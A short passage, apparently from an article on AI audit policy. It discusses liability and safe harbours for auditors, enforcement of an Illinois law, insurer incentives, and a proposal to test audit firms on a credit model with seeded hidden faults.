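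Auditors could also be held liable for careless reports. An auditor that has to compensate people who relied on such a report has good reason to look harder, but it may also write vague reports or refuse difficult clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and injured people cannot sue under it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Insurers could add some pressure, since an insurer that pays for an AI system's mistakes loses money if it relies on an overly favorable audit.

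A public oversight body could also test auditors' skill. It could give several firms the same credit model with ten hidden faults, such as a data field that leaks the outcome or a group whose applicants the model wrongly rejects, and publish how many each firm found. A bank choosing an auditor would learn more from these results than from a certificate, and firms that pass every client would have to show that they can recognise a bad model.
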